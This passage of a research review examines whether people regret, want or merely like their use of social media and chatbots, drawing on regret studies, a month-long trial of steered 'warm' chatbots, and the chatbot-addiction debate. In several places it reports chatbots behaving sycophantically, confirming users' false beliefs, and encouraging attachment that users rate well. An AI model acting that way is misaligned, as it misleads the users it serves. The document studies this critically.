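Regret reports come closest to measuring endorsement, and two of the studies described above matched them to individual sessions. Guo and colleagues collected data on 3,946 app sessions, about 183 hours of phone use. Before each sampled session, people reported why they were opening the app, so hindsight couldn't affect their answers. They most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by those they had started to browse social media. They regretted entertainment and looking for information less, messaging less still, and getting things done least.

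The researchers then used a language model to classify 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by what the person was doing. Its labels matched those of human coders about 79 percent of the time. People most regretted reading comments and watching content chosen by the app's algorithm, and least regretted messaging and searching. After the researchers accounted for the person's purpose, the length of the session and the activity, they found no significant difference in regret between the apps.

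Guo and colleagues' figures partly show what share of their use people regretted. Among the 181 social media sessions that people began in order to browse, the median regret score was 5 out of 7, so in at least half of them people agreed at least somewhat that they felt regret. When people opened the same apps to message someone, the median was 3, on the side of disagreement. Ahmed and colleagues report an average score of 3.46 out of 7, which suggests mild regret at most for a typical session. This average is more informative than their finding that 34 percent of sessions were "regretful". They counted a session as regretful if its score was above that person's own median, so even someone who regretted almost nothing would have some regretful sessions.

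In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the best predictor of regret was overrunning, meaning people's sense that they had spent more time than they intended. In separate models, regret was about twice as strongly linked to overrunning as to session length (0.76 against 0.36). With both in one model, the figure for overrunning barely changed (0.72), while the figure for length halved to 0.18. A long session that people had intended was therefore linked to much less regret than a short one that overran. Regret was also somewhat higher after sessions between midnight and ten in the morning. It seemed higher after people switched from a work app to social media, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on.

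The result about overrunning has a weakness, because people reported both their intention and their regret in a survey after the session. Someone who already feels bad about an hour on Instagram may decide that they only meant to stay for five minutes. Guo and colleagues recorded intentions beforehand and found a smaller effect when people strayed from their purpose. Sessions that people opened to message someone, and in which they did nothing else, scored 2.87 on average, compared with 3.02 when they drifted into browsing. Sessions that they opened to browse scored 3.95. Both studies could be right, since one measured straying from an intended time and the other from an intended activity. Still, the figure of 0.76 is probably too high, and testing it would require recording intended time before a session starts.

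Ahmed and colleagues tested whether phone records could predict that a coming session would score above the person's usual level of regret. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.536 for a person whose earlier answers it had never seen. After training on some of that person's own answers, it averaged 0.73, but only five of the 21 people reached 0.70 individually. Adding heart rate and movement from a smartwatch hardly changed the average. A large company with more than a week of data from 21 people could do better at inferring regret from its logs, but it would probably still have to ask each person about some of their sessions first.

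Mozilla's volunteers reported far less regret. They regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 videos they found by searching. These rates are hardly comparable with those from the phone studies, because Guo and colleagues asked about every sampled session, while Mozilla waited for people to press a button. Mozilla also left "regret" undefined on purpose, and many volunteers used it for videos they found objectionable. One person who mostly watched wilderness survival videos complained of repeatedly getting extreme right-wing channels. Research assistants judged that about 12 percent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended, most often because of misinformation. A person can regret seeing a false claim about an election without having felt compelled to watch it.

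People also click on videos out of curiosity, realize they aren't what they wanted, and keep watching anyway. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this tolerance in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described it as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. A system that measures success by clicks would count each of these videos as a success.

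Tolerance seems to make people return less often, even though it resembles wanting without liking. In records from shopping and short-video services, Zou and colleagues found that people who showed more tolerance became less active. They then ran a trial on a video platform with millions of users, in which the recommender stopped treating tolerated videos as signs of interest. The share of people who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67 percent. Most people who keep getting videos they don't like apparently leave gradually, as the unhappy users did in the table above. Someone who watches more and more of these videos is unusual, and more likely to have a problem.

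### Does regret show compulsion or learned guilt?

People can regret phone use because they lost control of it or because they have learned to feel guilty about it. Someone who has read for years that scrolling is an addiction may feel bad about an ordinary half-hour on their phone.

The phone studies offer some evidence that guilt isn't the whole explanation. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, about 80 percent of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, and only 20 percent was between people. General guilt about phones should raise a person's regret score for every session, yet people regretted aimless browsing much more than messaging. But learned guilt could produce much the same pattern, because newspapers warn about endless feeds and late-night scrolling but seldom about texting a friend.

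People who feel addicted to an app may not have a stronger urge to use it. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) recruited 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok and 113 who did not, and had them choose repeatedly whether to make an effort to earn time on the app. From these choices, the researchers estimated each person's general readiness to work for TikTok, separately from how much effort was required or reward was offered, and used it as a measure of wanting. They found no sign that this readiness differed between the groups, but the evidence was weak because the data were only about one and a half times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

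In a separate experiment, 95 people from the general population worked to earn time on both TikTok and Netflix. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, as an addiction explanation would predict, but this was because people liked TikTok less. They wanted it about as much as Netflix. Across the experiments, the size of the gap was unrelated to how addicted people said they were.

This is evidence against using "I feel addicted" as a measure of wanting, at least for TikTok. It is weaker evidence about compulsion, because incentive salience comes in bursts, and an effort task at a scheduled time may miss the urge the same person feels in bed with a phone beside them.

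Some researchers think that calling heavy use an "addiction" is itself harmful. USC Dornsife's *No, you are not addicted to your digital device* argues that people who find a habit hard to break may conclude that they are addicted and tell others so, and that this belief makes them feel less able to change. It cites an analysis of more than 9,000 Facebook users, in which those with strong habits posted less as soon as the site changed its design. This is good evidence that familiar cues sustain heavy use, but it doesn't test the effect of the word. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear heavy use described as an addiction or as a habit, then compare their regret and their usage logs. If regret rose only in the group that heard "addiction" while use stayed the same in both, the label would be responsible.

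A company can make a rougher check with the data it has. If regret jumps in the week of a widely read story about addiction, and rises as much among people who visit twice a week as among those who visit 20 times a day, the story is a more likely cause than compulsion. People who post on Reddit that they are addicted to a chatbot may likewise be describing an urge to use it or only their worry about using it.

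### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Chatbot users sometimes express regret in the conversation itself, so researchers can find it without a survey. Sharma and colleagues looked for such regret in their study of disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's claims about being persecuted. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

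To compare these risks with users' ratings, the researchers classified about 500,000 more conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of risk, and the pattern was similar across topics. Users apparently liked firm verdicts and ready-made scripts, much as ChatGPT users had liked the overly agreeable update that OpenAI withdrew.

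Ratings dropped once users realized something had gone wrong. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical complaint. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values in this way got a thumbs-up much less often than average. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false still got a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of these users expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

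So a high rating or an absence of regret can mean that someone hasn't yet seen the harm. Dana's ratings might stay in the 80s until she notices how the chatbot has harmed her, then drop all at once. A company waiting for a gradual decline would have no warning. Asking about regret wouldn't help with someone who still doesn't see the harm.

The comparison has limits. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could only find regret that a user expressed in the same conversation. Someone who gave a thumbs-up on Monday and regretted the advice on Friday, in a new chat or to a friend, would count as satisfied. They also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People with personal problems may give positive ratings more readily.

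Regretting one message is also different from being unable to stay away. The conversations closest to compulsion were those the researchers classed as severe reliance. In some of these, users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first, and kept coming back after saying they meant to manage on their own. Because the researchers didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, they couldn't tell whether these people had once used Claude less or enjoyed it more.

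## Evidence from chatbot studies

Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, but Kirk and colleagues ran a trial that followed the same people for a month. That trial is the most direct evidence so far that some people come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures, mainly because of how the researchers measured wanting.

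### A month with a warm or distant chatbot

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues signed up 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91 percent reached the final session.

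The chatbots differed in how strongly their replies invited a relationship, a trait Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. The warmest version wrote emotional replies like a close friend, and the most distant one wrote like an impersonal tool.

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to give it written instructions, but a user can undo these by asking for a different tone. When the researchers simulated such requests, the warmth of chatbots with written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale. They therefore altered the model's internal calculations instead, which kept the change below a quarter of a point.

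A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce each word. From about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a distant one, the researchers worked out a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards warmth. Such a list is called a steering vector. They added it to the activations at one layer whenever the model replied:

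new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes the replies warmer, a negative λ makes them more distant, and zero leaves the model unchanged. The trial tested five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people on each. It used Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024 that is far less capable than the chatbots people use now.

Researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the chatbot. They also randomized whether people discussed their own emotional lives or debated UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. People who seek out a warm chatbot may be lonelier than people who don't, but random assignment spreads lonelier people evenly across the groups.

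In a separate study, 1,506 people took part in a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, then answered follow-up questions five weeks later. Comparing the two studies suggests what a month of use adds to a single session. This comparison is less reliable than comparisons within the trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users and flatter them. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. If people got tired of the warmer chatbots, either the warmth or the sycophancy could be the reason.

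After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was on sliders from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also rated their agreement with several statements about attachment, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues called this rating separation distress and used it to measure wanting when they looked at individuals.

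### What changed over four weeks

People liked the warmer chatbots more at first, but rated them 0.17 points less engaging with each session. People who used the distant versions gradually came to like them more. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable.

A fall of 0.17 points per session comes to about three points out of 100 over the month, which is small. Fading novelty is a better explanation for it than survey fatigue. A chatbot that writes like a friend is more surprising on the first day than one that writes like a reference book, so its ratings have more room to drop. Survey fatigue probably isn't the cause, since people tired of filling in sliders should have marked down the distant chatbots too.

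Separation distress went up by 1.92 points a week, or nearly six points between the first Friday and the fourth. At the end of the month, people with warmer chatbots also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people with distant ones, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind five weeks later, so repeated contact seems to matter.

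The chatbot's appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked below maximum warmth, at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Drug dependence usually deepens with the dose, so the comparison with drugs fails here. But a company can get the strongest attachment without building the warmest possible chatbot. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, the recent ones averaged about λ = 0.3, close to the level at which attachment peaked.

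The researchers found no sign that a warm chatbot improved or harmed people's emotional or social health. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between people with warm and distant chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out a large average effect in either direction over a month.

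Warm chatbots lifted people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than distant ones, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who talked about their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit, because the policy group had improved relative to people who had only one session, while the emotional group had not changed.

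These results matter for the comparison with addiction because compulsion in Robinson and Berridge's sense often continues despite dire consequences. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't find this pattern and suggest that chatbot use may crowd out better activities without doing direct harm. An average can still hide serious harm to a few people. If five of the 2,000 participants had become much more depressed, the average would hardly have moved.

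### The goodbye test

Because people's reports of their feelings can be unreliable, Kirk and colleagues also tested what participants would do. At the end of the study, they told everyone that the servers were about to shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed to say goodbye gave up their own time.

Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye. People who reported more sadness were also more willing to give up time, which is good evidence that the sadness question measures something real.

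It is much weaker evidence that warmth makes people want a chatbot. Goodbyes were most common at λ = 0.5, but they were also common with the most distant version. The overall difference between warm and distant chatbots was not statistically significant. Some people who said goodbye to the most distant version seem to have regretted it. Afterwards, 15.8 percent of them felt more negative about the AI, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

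People may also say goodbye out of politeness. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 percent of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had used only once. Most of those people can't have been attached to it. The increase over the month is more informative, although the people in the two studies may have differed in other ways. A final goodbye is also a poor substitute for a record of return visits, because someone can be glad to have a proper ending and never think about the chatbot again.

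### Sorting people by two slopes

These results are all averages, so wanting could be rising in some people while liking falls in others. To look for both changes in the same person, Kirk and colleagues estimated a slope for liking for each participant from the combined likeability and engagingness ratings over 20 sessions, and a slope for wanting from separation distress over four Fridays.

They did not fit each person's line separately, as in the calculation for Dana. They used a mixed-effects model, in which

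a person's slope = the average slope + that person's deviation from it

When someone's answers are few or erratic, the model shrinks their estimated deviation from the average slope towards zero, which keeps one unusual Friday answer from dominating the result. But it also gives someone whose four answers show no clear trend a slope close to the average, which was upward for separation distress.

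Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether each slope was above or below zero. The table shows the results and, in brackets, the shares expected if the two trends were unrelated.

| | Liking rising | Liking falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rising** | 45.2% (40.2%) | 23.0% (28.0%) |
| **Wanting falling** | 13.8% (18.8%) | 18.1% (13.1%) |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That label is strong for a rule that ignores the size of a change. Someone whose liking fell by one point over the month and whose sadness rose by one point is counted the same as someone whose scores moved by forty. The researchers ran further checks on the size of the slopes, but the published shares depend only on their direction.

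The random assignment gives better evidence than the share itself. Using relationship-seeking chatbots instead of distant ones added about one person to the dependency group for every 23 users. Discussing emotional topics instead of political ones had a similar effect. Combining a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional topics added one person for every 11, compared with having neither. The combined result is the most convincing, with a p-value of 0.002. The result for relationship-seeking chatbots alone had a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test, so an ordinary two-sided test would have given 0.05, the usual cut-off.

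These results imply that about 21 percent of people with distant chatbots were in the dependency group, compared with about 25 percent of those with warm ones. For the combined comparison, the shares were about 18 and 27 percent. So nearly one in five people who debated government policy with a deliberately impersonal chatbot met the researchers' criterion for signs of dependency. It seems unlikely that many of them were becoming dependent, but a company that used the same criterion to find people in trouble would flag all of them.

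The extra cases could also come mostly from falling enjoyment. Warm chatbots start out more appealing and then lose that appeal, so liking will decline for more of their users. Even if sadness at the end of the week rose equally often with both kinds of chatbot, more users of the warm kind would still fall into the dependency group. The published figures for the groups don't separate this from a real increase in wanting.

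### Did wanting and liking come apart?

The bracketed figures in the table come from a simple calculation. Liking fell for 41.1 percent of participants (23.0 + 18.1), and wanting rose for 68.2 percent (45.2 + 23.0). If a change in one had nothing to do with a change in the other, the share with both would be

0.411 × 0.682 = 0.280

or about 28 percent. The actual share was 23 percent, so fewer people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less than unrelated trends would have produced.

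In the same figures, 77 percent of people who came to like the chatbot more also became sadder at the end of the week, compared with 56 percent of those who came to like it less. People who lost interest in the chatbot were less likely to miss it.

Wanting could still outgrow liking in some people. Robinson and Berridge expect strong sensitization only in a susceptible minority, and the 23 percent could include such a minority. But the 23 percent figure is not evidence that this minority exists.

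Measurement error could have moved the share either way. Random error in the slopes hides any link between them, which would bring the share closer to 28 percent than it should be. But some people may have drifted towards the top of every slider over the month, whatever the question, which would make wanting and liking seem to move together more than they did.

### What the sadness question measured

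The trial could not test whether returns and ratings diverged, because participants couldn't choose how often to return. The researchers scheduled one session each weekday, paid people to attend and allowed them to miss only one a week. Nearly 79 percent attended every session. Someone who wanted to talk to the chatbot more often would have the same attendance record as someone who came only for the money.

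That left separation distress as the measure of wanting, and it is not a very good measure. People are often sad when something they enjoy ends, such as a holiday or a good novel, so the answer partly measures liking. This may be one reason it and liking moved together. A survey at the end of Friday's session could also easily miss bursts of wanting at other times.

The Friday survey asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between the daily sessions, which comes closer to measuring wanting. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers with those to a question about acting on the AI's information or advice, and called the result reliance. They didn't use that measure to sort people into the four groups. Repeating the sorting with only the question about between-session conversations would be a useful check and wouldn't need new participants.

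The sadness question also changed its meaning in the last week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant that the conversations would resume on Monday, but on the fourth it meant that they had ended for good. A participant could therefore give a higher answer that week without feeling any more drawn to the chatbot than before.

The published slope can't show whether this happened, because one late jump would be enough to produce it. Suppose that average sadness is level for the first three weeks and then jumps by d points. With four weeks, the bottom half of the slope formula is 5 and the top half is 1.5 × d, so

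slope = 1.5d / 5 = 0.3d

A jump of 6.4 points in the final week would give a slope of 1.92 points a week, even if nothing had changed before then. Gradual sensitization should also raise the answers in the second and third weeks. Researchers could settle whether the trial's ending caused the rise by running a longer trial and telling half of the participants that they would continue for another month. If their sadness rose as much in the fourth week as everyone else's, the ending couldn't be the cause.

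None of this undermines the randomized finding that people with warmer chatbots became more interested in AI companionship, because that result rests on a different question and the end of the study affected everyone. But someone who had discovered a useful product would also report an interest in future companionship.

### What people did with extra time

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which they told 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but let them use it for longer. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day.

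The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The type of voice and the type of conversation had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. How much people chose to use the chatbot was a better predictor. Those who used it more had worse outcomes, whichever version the researchers had given them. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to be more dependent on it and to report more problematic use.

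Extra time is in some ways a better sign of wanting than sadness on a Friday, because people have to give something up for it. If some participants were starting to use the chatbot compulsively, we would expect them to go well beyond five minutes and report problems, and the researchers found this pattern. But they didn't randomly assign the extra time. Loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot for longer, or the long conversations may have made them lonelier by leaving less time for friends. Something else, such as losing a job, may also have caused both.

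*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* offers some evidence on whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use, from more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use, but increased use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is probably more reliable, so pre-existing loneliness is hard to dismiss as an explanation for the link. The analyses were exploratory, though, and both effects could be real.

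The trial also cannot show whether use and enjoyment diverged, because enjoyment was not one of its four outcomes. A participant who spent an hour a day with ChatGPT because they enjoyed it would look the same as one who no longer enjoyed it but could not stop. Kirk and colleagues collected repeated ratings but fixed the visits, while the MIT and OpenAI researchers let participants use ChatGPT freely but had no comparable record of enjoyment.

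The two trials' findings on whether a chatbot's manner matters may also be compatible, even though they seem to differ. An engaging voice is a milder change than a steering vector, whose effect users can't undo by talking to the model. Kirk and colleagues also had twice as many participants, which made small effects easier to detect.

### The missing study

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that links real chatbot logs to repeated ratings from the same people. Several studies from that year have some of these elements.

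*Tailored to you* (2026) asked people to rate a chatbot after each of five sessions on how competent, useful and appropriate it was, how close they felt to it, and whether they would act on its advice. Five sessions are enough to see a first impression fade but too few to see a habit form. High ratings for usefulness or closeness also don't necessarily mean that people enjoyed using the chatbot.

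*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots, 439 of whom completed a later survey. People who had interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using the chatbot, with the odds nearly doubling for each one-unit increase in intensity. Using it for companionship or confiding in it did not significantly predict continued use. Habit, wanting and satisfaction could each explain the link between intensity and continued use.

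The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reported their chatbot use and whether they felt dependent. Those who felt dependent typically said that their use had "increased a lot", while the others said that it had "increased a little". How often people used a chatbot, and how their use had changed, seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did. This gives some support for tracking changes in how often a person returns. But the participants reported both their use and their dependence, at the same time, and someone who already feels dependent may remember a steeper increase than a log would show. Participants in Andrews and colleagues' study guessed that they used their phones less than half as many times a day as they actually did.

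A chatbot company could run the missing study without much difficulty. For six months, it would let people use the chatbot as often as they liked and ask one question about enjoyment after a few randomly chosen visits by each person. Giving a randomly chosen group a less warm version would show whether warmth changes the trend in returns, the trend in ratings or both. The company would also have to keep the chatbot otherwise unchanged, or at least record every update, because a new model could affect both trends.

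### The dispute over chatbot addiction

While the trials measured small changes in ordinary people, other researchers have looked for people who already have problems with their chatbot use. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users described addictive chatbot use. They conclude that chatbot addiction is a distinct behavioural phenomenon. In a University of British Columbia news release, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Shen calls the paper the first to "make a strong case for AI addiction".

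The researchers compared the accounts with psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance (needing more of it for the same effect), withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse after trying to cut down. Users reported symptoms that matched these components, including conflict and relapse. Neither four-week trial could show relapse, because researchers had asked all participants to keep using the chatbot.

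Shen and colleagues sort the accounts into three types. Some people were absorbed in role-play and fantasy worlds, some treated a chatbot as a close friend or partner, and others couldn't stop asking it questions, which the researchers call an epistemic rabbit hole. This last type would be hard to find in a usage log because each visit would contain a specific request and a useful answer, which is normally good evidence that someone came back because the chatbot was helpful.

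In all three types, according to the researchers, users could get exactly what they wanted with minimal effort, as if from a genie. If that is right, some compulsive users may keep enjoying their conversations a great deal. A company that looked only for falling ratings would miss these users, because their ratings would stay high and flat while their visits increased, like the liking reported by the drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder.

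The study can't show how common addictive chatbot use is, because the researchers searched Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and kept the posts that described addictive use. Someone who used a chatbot for six hours a day and felt fine about it would not have appeared. The researchers also couldn't check the accounts against logs or interview people to find out how badly their lives had suffered. They thought cases were rare and wanted a varied collection, so Reddit was a sensible choice. But the posts are weak support for a new diagnosis, especially since Gunschera and colleagues found that people who called themselves addicted to TikTok didn't seem more willing to work for it.

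Shen and colleagues were partly answering critics who consider the idea of chatbot addiction premature. One critique, *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, notes that researchers had already built at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such a scale will give some people high scores whether or not a disorder exists. The critique asks for convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which it finds existing research doesn't provide. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, also notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

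A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion in late 2026. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots. They accept that these relationships can mean a great deal to people, but conclude that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

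To count as attached, the reviewers say, a person must want to stay close to the other party, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feel distress when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues' sadness question covers only the last of these. For problematic use, the reviewers look for loss of control, use that crowds out other priorities, or use that continues despite conflict and real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't qualify by itself.

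The review also has weaknesses. The team no longer had the records of its original database search, so it had to go back and verify each study, and the resulting set of 12 is not exhaustive. The review includes robots as well as chatbots, although the reviewers try to keep them separate. It covers work from 2010 to 2025, so it does not include Shen and colleagues' paper, which appeared in January 2026. The verdict is best read as "unproven", since a dozen studies designed mostly to measure something else could hardly have supported a stronger one.

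The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Reddit accounts make it likely that some people have lost control of their chatbot use and suffered for it. That is unsurprising, given how many people use chatbots and how many other activities a few people can't stop. The critics are most convincing when they argue against treating these accounts as proof of a new disorder, or heavy use as a symptom of one. Even for video games, which researchers have studied for much longer, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder typically requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm over 12 months, which a four-week trial is too short to show.

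Researchers could test the Reddit accounts fairly easily by asking the people who posted them to donate their chat histories, as the undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* did. A post such as "I quit last week and I'm back already" has a date, so researchers could check the history to see whether the person really stopped, how soon they returned and how much they used the chatbot afterwards. They would still have to ask how much the person had enjoyed it, because the history wouldn't show that.

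## Evidence from social media, phones and games

Researchers have studied social media, phones and games for longer than chatbots, and with larger samples. A few have asked people about wanting and liking separately, and others have matched survey answers to the companies' logs, but almost none have done both with the same people.

### Asking social media users about wanting and liking

*The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022) reports a survey of 411 people aged 18 to 30. Participants rated how much they agreed with four statements about wanting, such as feeling a strong desire to check social media when they saw their phone, and four about liking, such as getting pleasure from using it. They also reported how often they checked social media, how many hours a day they spent on it, and which of nine symptoms of problematic use they had.

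The participants then saw the logos of networks they had used in the past week, each with a red badge showing one notification. They rated how much each logo made them want to check that account. The researchers subtracted the ratings for ordinary logos, such as the app store's, so that someone who rated everything highly wouldn't seem especially drawn to social media.

People who reacted more strongly to the logos checked more often (a correlation of 0.21) and scored higher on wanting (also 0.21). The correlations with liking (0.07), hours of use (0.03) and problematic use (0.08) were too small to distinguish from zero. The link between cues and wanting fits incentive-sensitization theory, but a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in checking.

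The direct questions about wanting did better. The table shows the share of the variation between people that liking explained, and the additional share that wanting explained after accounting for liking.

| | Explained by liking | Added by wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| How often people checked | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Symptoms of problematic use | 5.4% | 12.4% |

Wanting and liking correlated at 0.38. Liking was entered into the regression first, so it was credited with any variance that both could explain. Adding wanting still explained further variance in checking and symptoms, about twice as much as liking had explained.

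Liking seems to predict hours of use only slightly better than wanting does. With both in the model, the coefficients were 0.171 for liking and 0.156 for wanting. Those figures imply that if wanting had been entered first, it would have explained about 4.9 percent of the variation in hours and left about 2.5 percent for liking. So time spent reflects wanting and liking about equally, while checking mostly reflects wanting.

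People with more symptoms liked social media slightly more, with a correlation of 0.23, but this link faded once the analysis controlled for wanting.

One weakness is that the questions overlap. Someone who says they feel strong urges to check social media will probably also say that they check it often, and may tick "preoccupation" on a list of symptoms. Part of the 12 or 13 percent could therefore come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

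A reaction-time task avoided this problem. Participants pressed one key to make a logo grow, as if they were moving towards it, and another to make it shrink. On average they approached social media logos 118 milliseconds faster than ordinary ones. Participants with a stronger tendency to do this also checked social media more often, but the tendency explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in checking and did not predict hours of use or symptoms. Wadsley and Ihssen conclude that most young users have this automatic tendency, so a company that could detect it would mainly find ordinary users.

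A second task used money to measure wanting. Participants chose between £1 and twice as many likes on their next post. If they chose the likes, the offer of money went up, eventually to £100. People who turned down larger sums checked social media slightly more often (0.14), but they didn't spend more time on it or have more symptoms.

Frequent checkers may also be looking for something they enjoy. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, analysed the reasons the same 411 people gave for using social media. Checking was associated with a desire for approval, comparison with other people and fear of missing out, but also with looking for enjoyable content.

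### Heavier use of drugs and everyday activities

File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, made a broader comparison, covering four kinds of substance (alcohol, nicotine, cannabis and other drugs) and ten behaviours, including social media, gaming, gambling, shopping and work. They recruited 749 adults through social media and a Hungarian news site, and asked each person about wanting and liking only for the substances or behaviours they reported overdoing in the past year. Of these adults, 679 named at least one, giving 2,770 reports in total.

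File and colleagues asked people to imagine a situation, such as sitting in front of their favourite drink. To measure liking, they had people rate how good they expected to feel before, during and after the activity. To measure wanting, they had people rate how much willpower they would need to resist starting, to stop once they had begun, and to go without for 24 hours afterwards. The researchers chose willpower because a recovering drinker can sincerely not want a drink and still struggle to refuse one.

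They then compared these answers with intensity of use, which is how often people did the activity each week multiplied by how much they did each time. The figures below are the change in each rating, in standard deviations, when intensity rose by one standard deviation.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Liking | −0.09 | −0.07 | No reliable change |

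Heavier users wanted the activity more and expected to like it very slightly less. The gap was widest afterwards, but much of that may be because only the "after" question named a period of 24 hours. Going a day without drinking is easier for someone who drinks only on Saturdays than for someone who drinks every night and has to break a routine. File and colleagues acknowledge that the 24-hour period may have inflated heavy users' answers, so the smaller figures for before and during are more reliable.

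Moderate users of the behaviours expected to feel slightly good afterwards, while heavy users expected to feel neutral. The direction was reversed for substances, where moderate users expected to feel slightly bad and heavy users slightly good, perhaps because the drug relieved their withdrawal. If apps follow the pattern for behaviours, a company might learn more by asking how people feel after a session than during it. But the researchers pooled social media with activities as different as shopping and overwork, so this is only weak evidence about apps.

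File and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking predicted the severity of overuse. Their severity score combined how much each person used everything they overdid, how many such things there were, and how strongly the person agreed that they had overdone them. They measured wanting and liking for the activity where each person's wanting most exceeded their liking. Wanting predicted severity fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.55, while liking had no significant link to it.

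This is the separation the theory requires. But the researchers compared heavy users with lighter ones at a single point in time instead of following people as their use increased, so some of the heavy users may always have found the activity hard to resist.

### Facebook users with problems

Both of those surveys relied on people's own reports of their usage. Cheng and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, matched their survey to four weeks of server records. They counted use as problematic if the person reported serious harm to their sleep, relationships, work or life in general, along with either very little control over their time on Facebook or strong worry about missing posts. By this definition, 3.1 percent of American users had a problem. The researchers call this an upper bound because stricter definitions would include fewer people.

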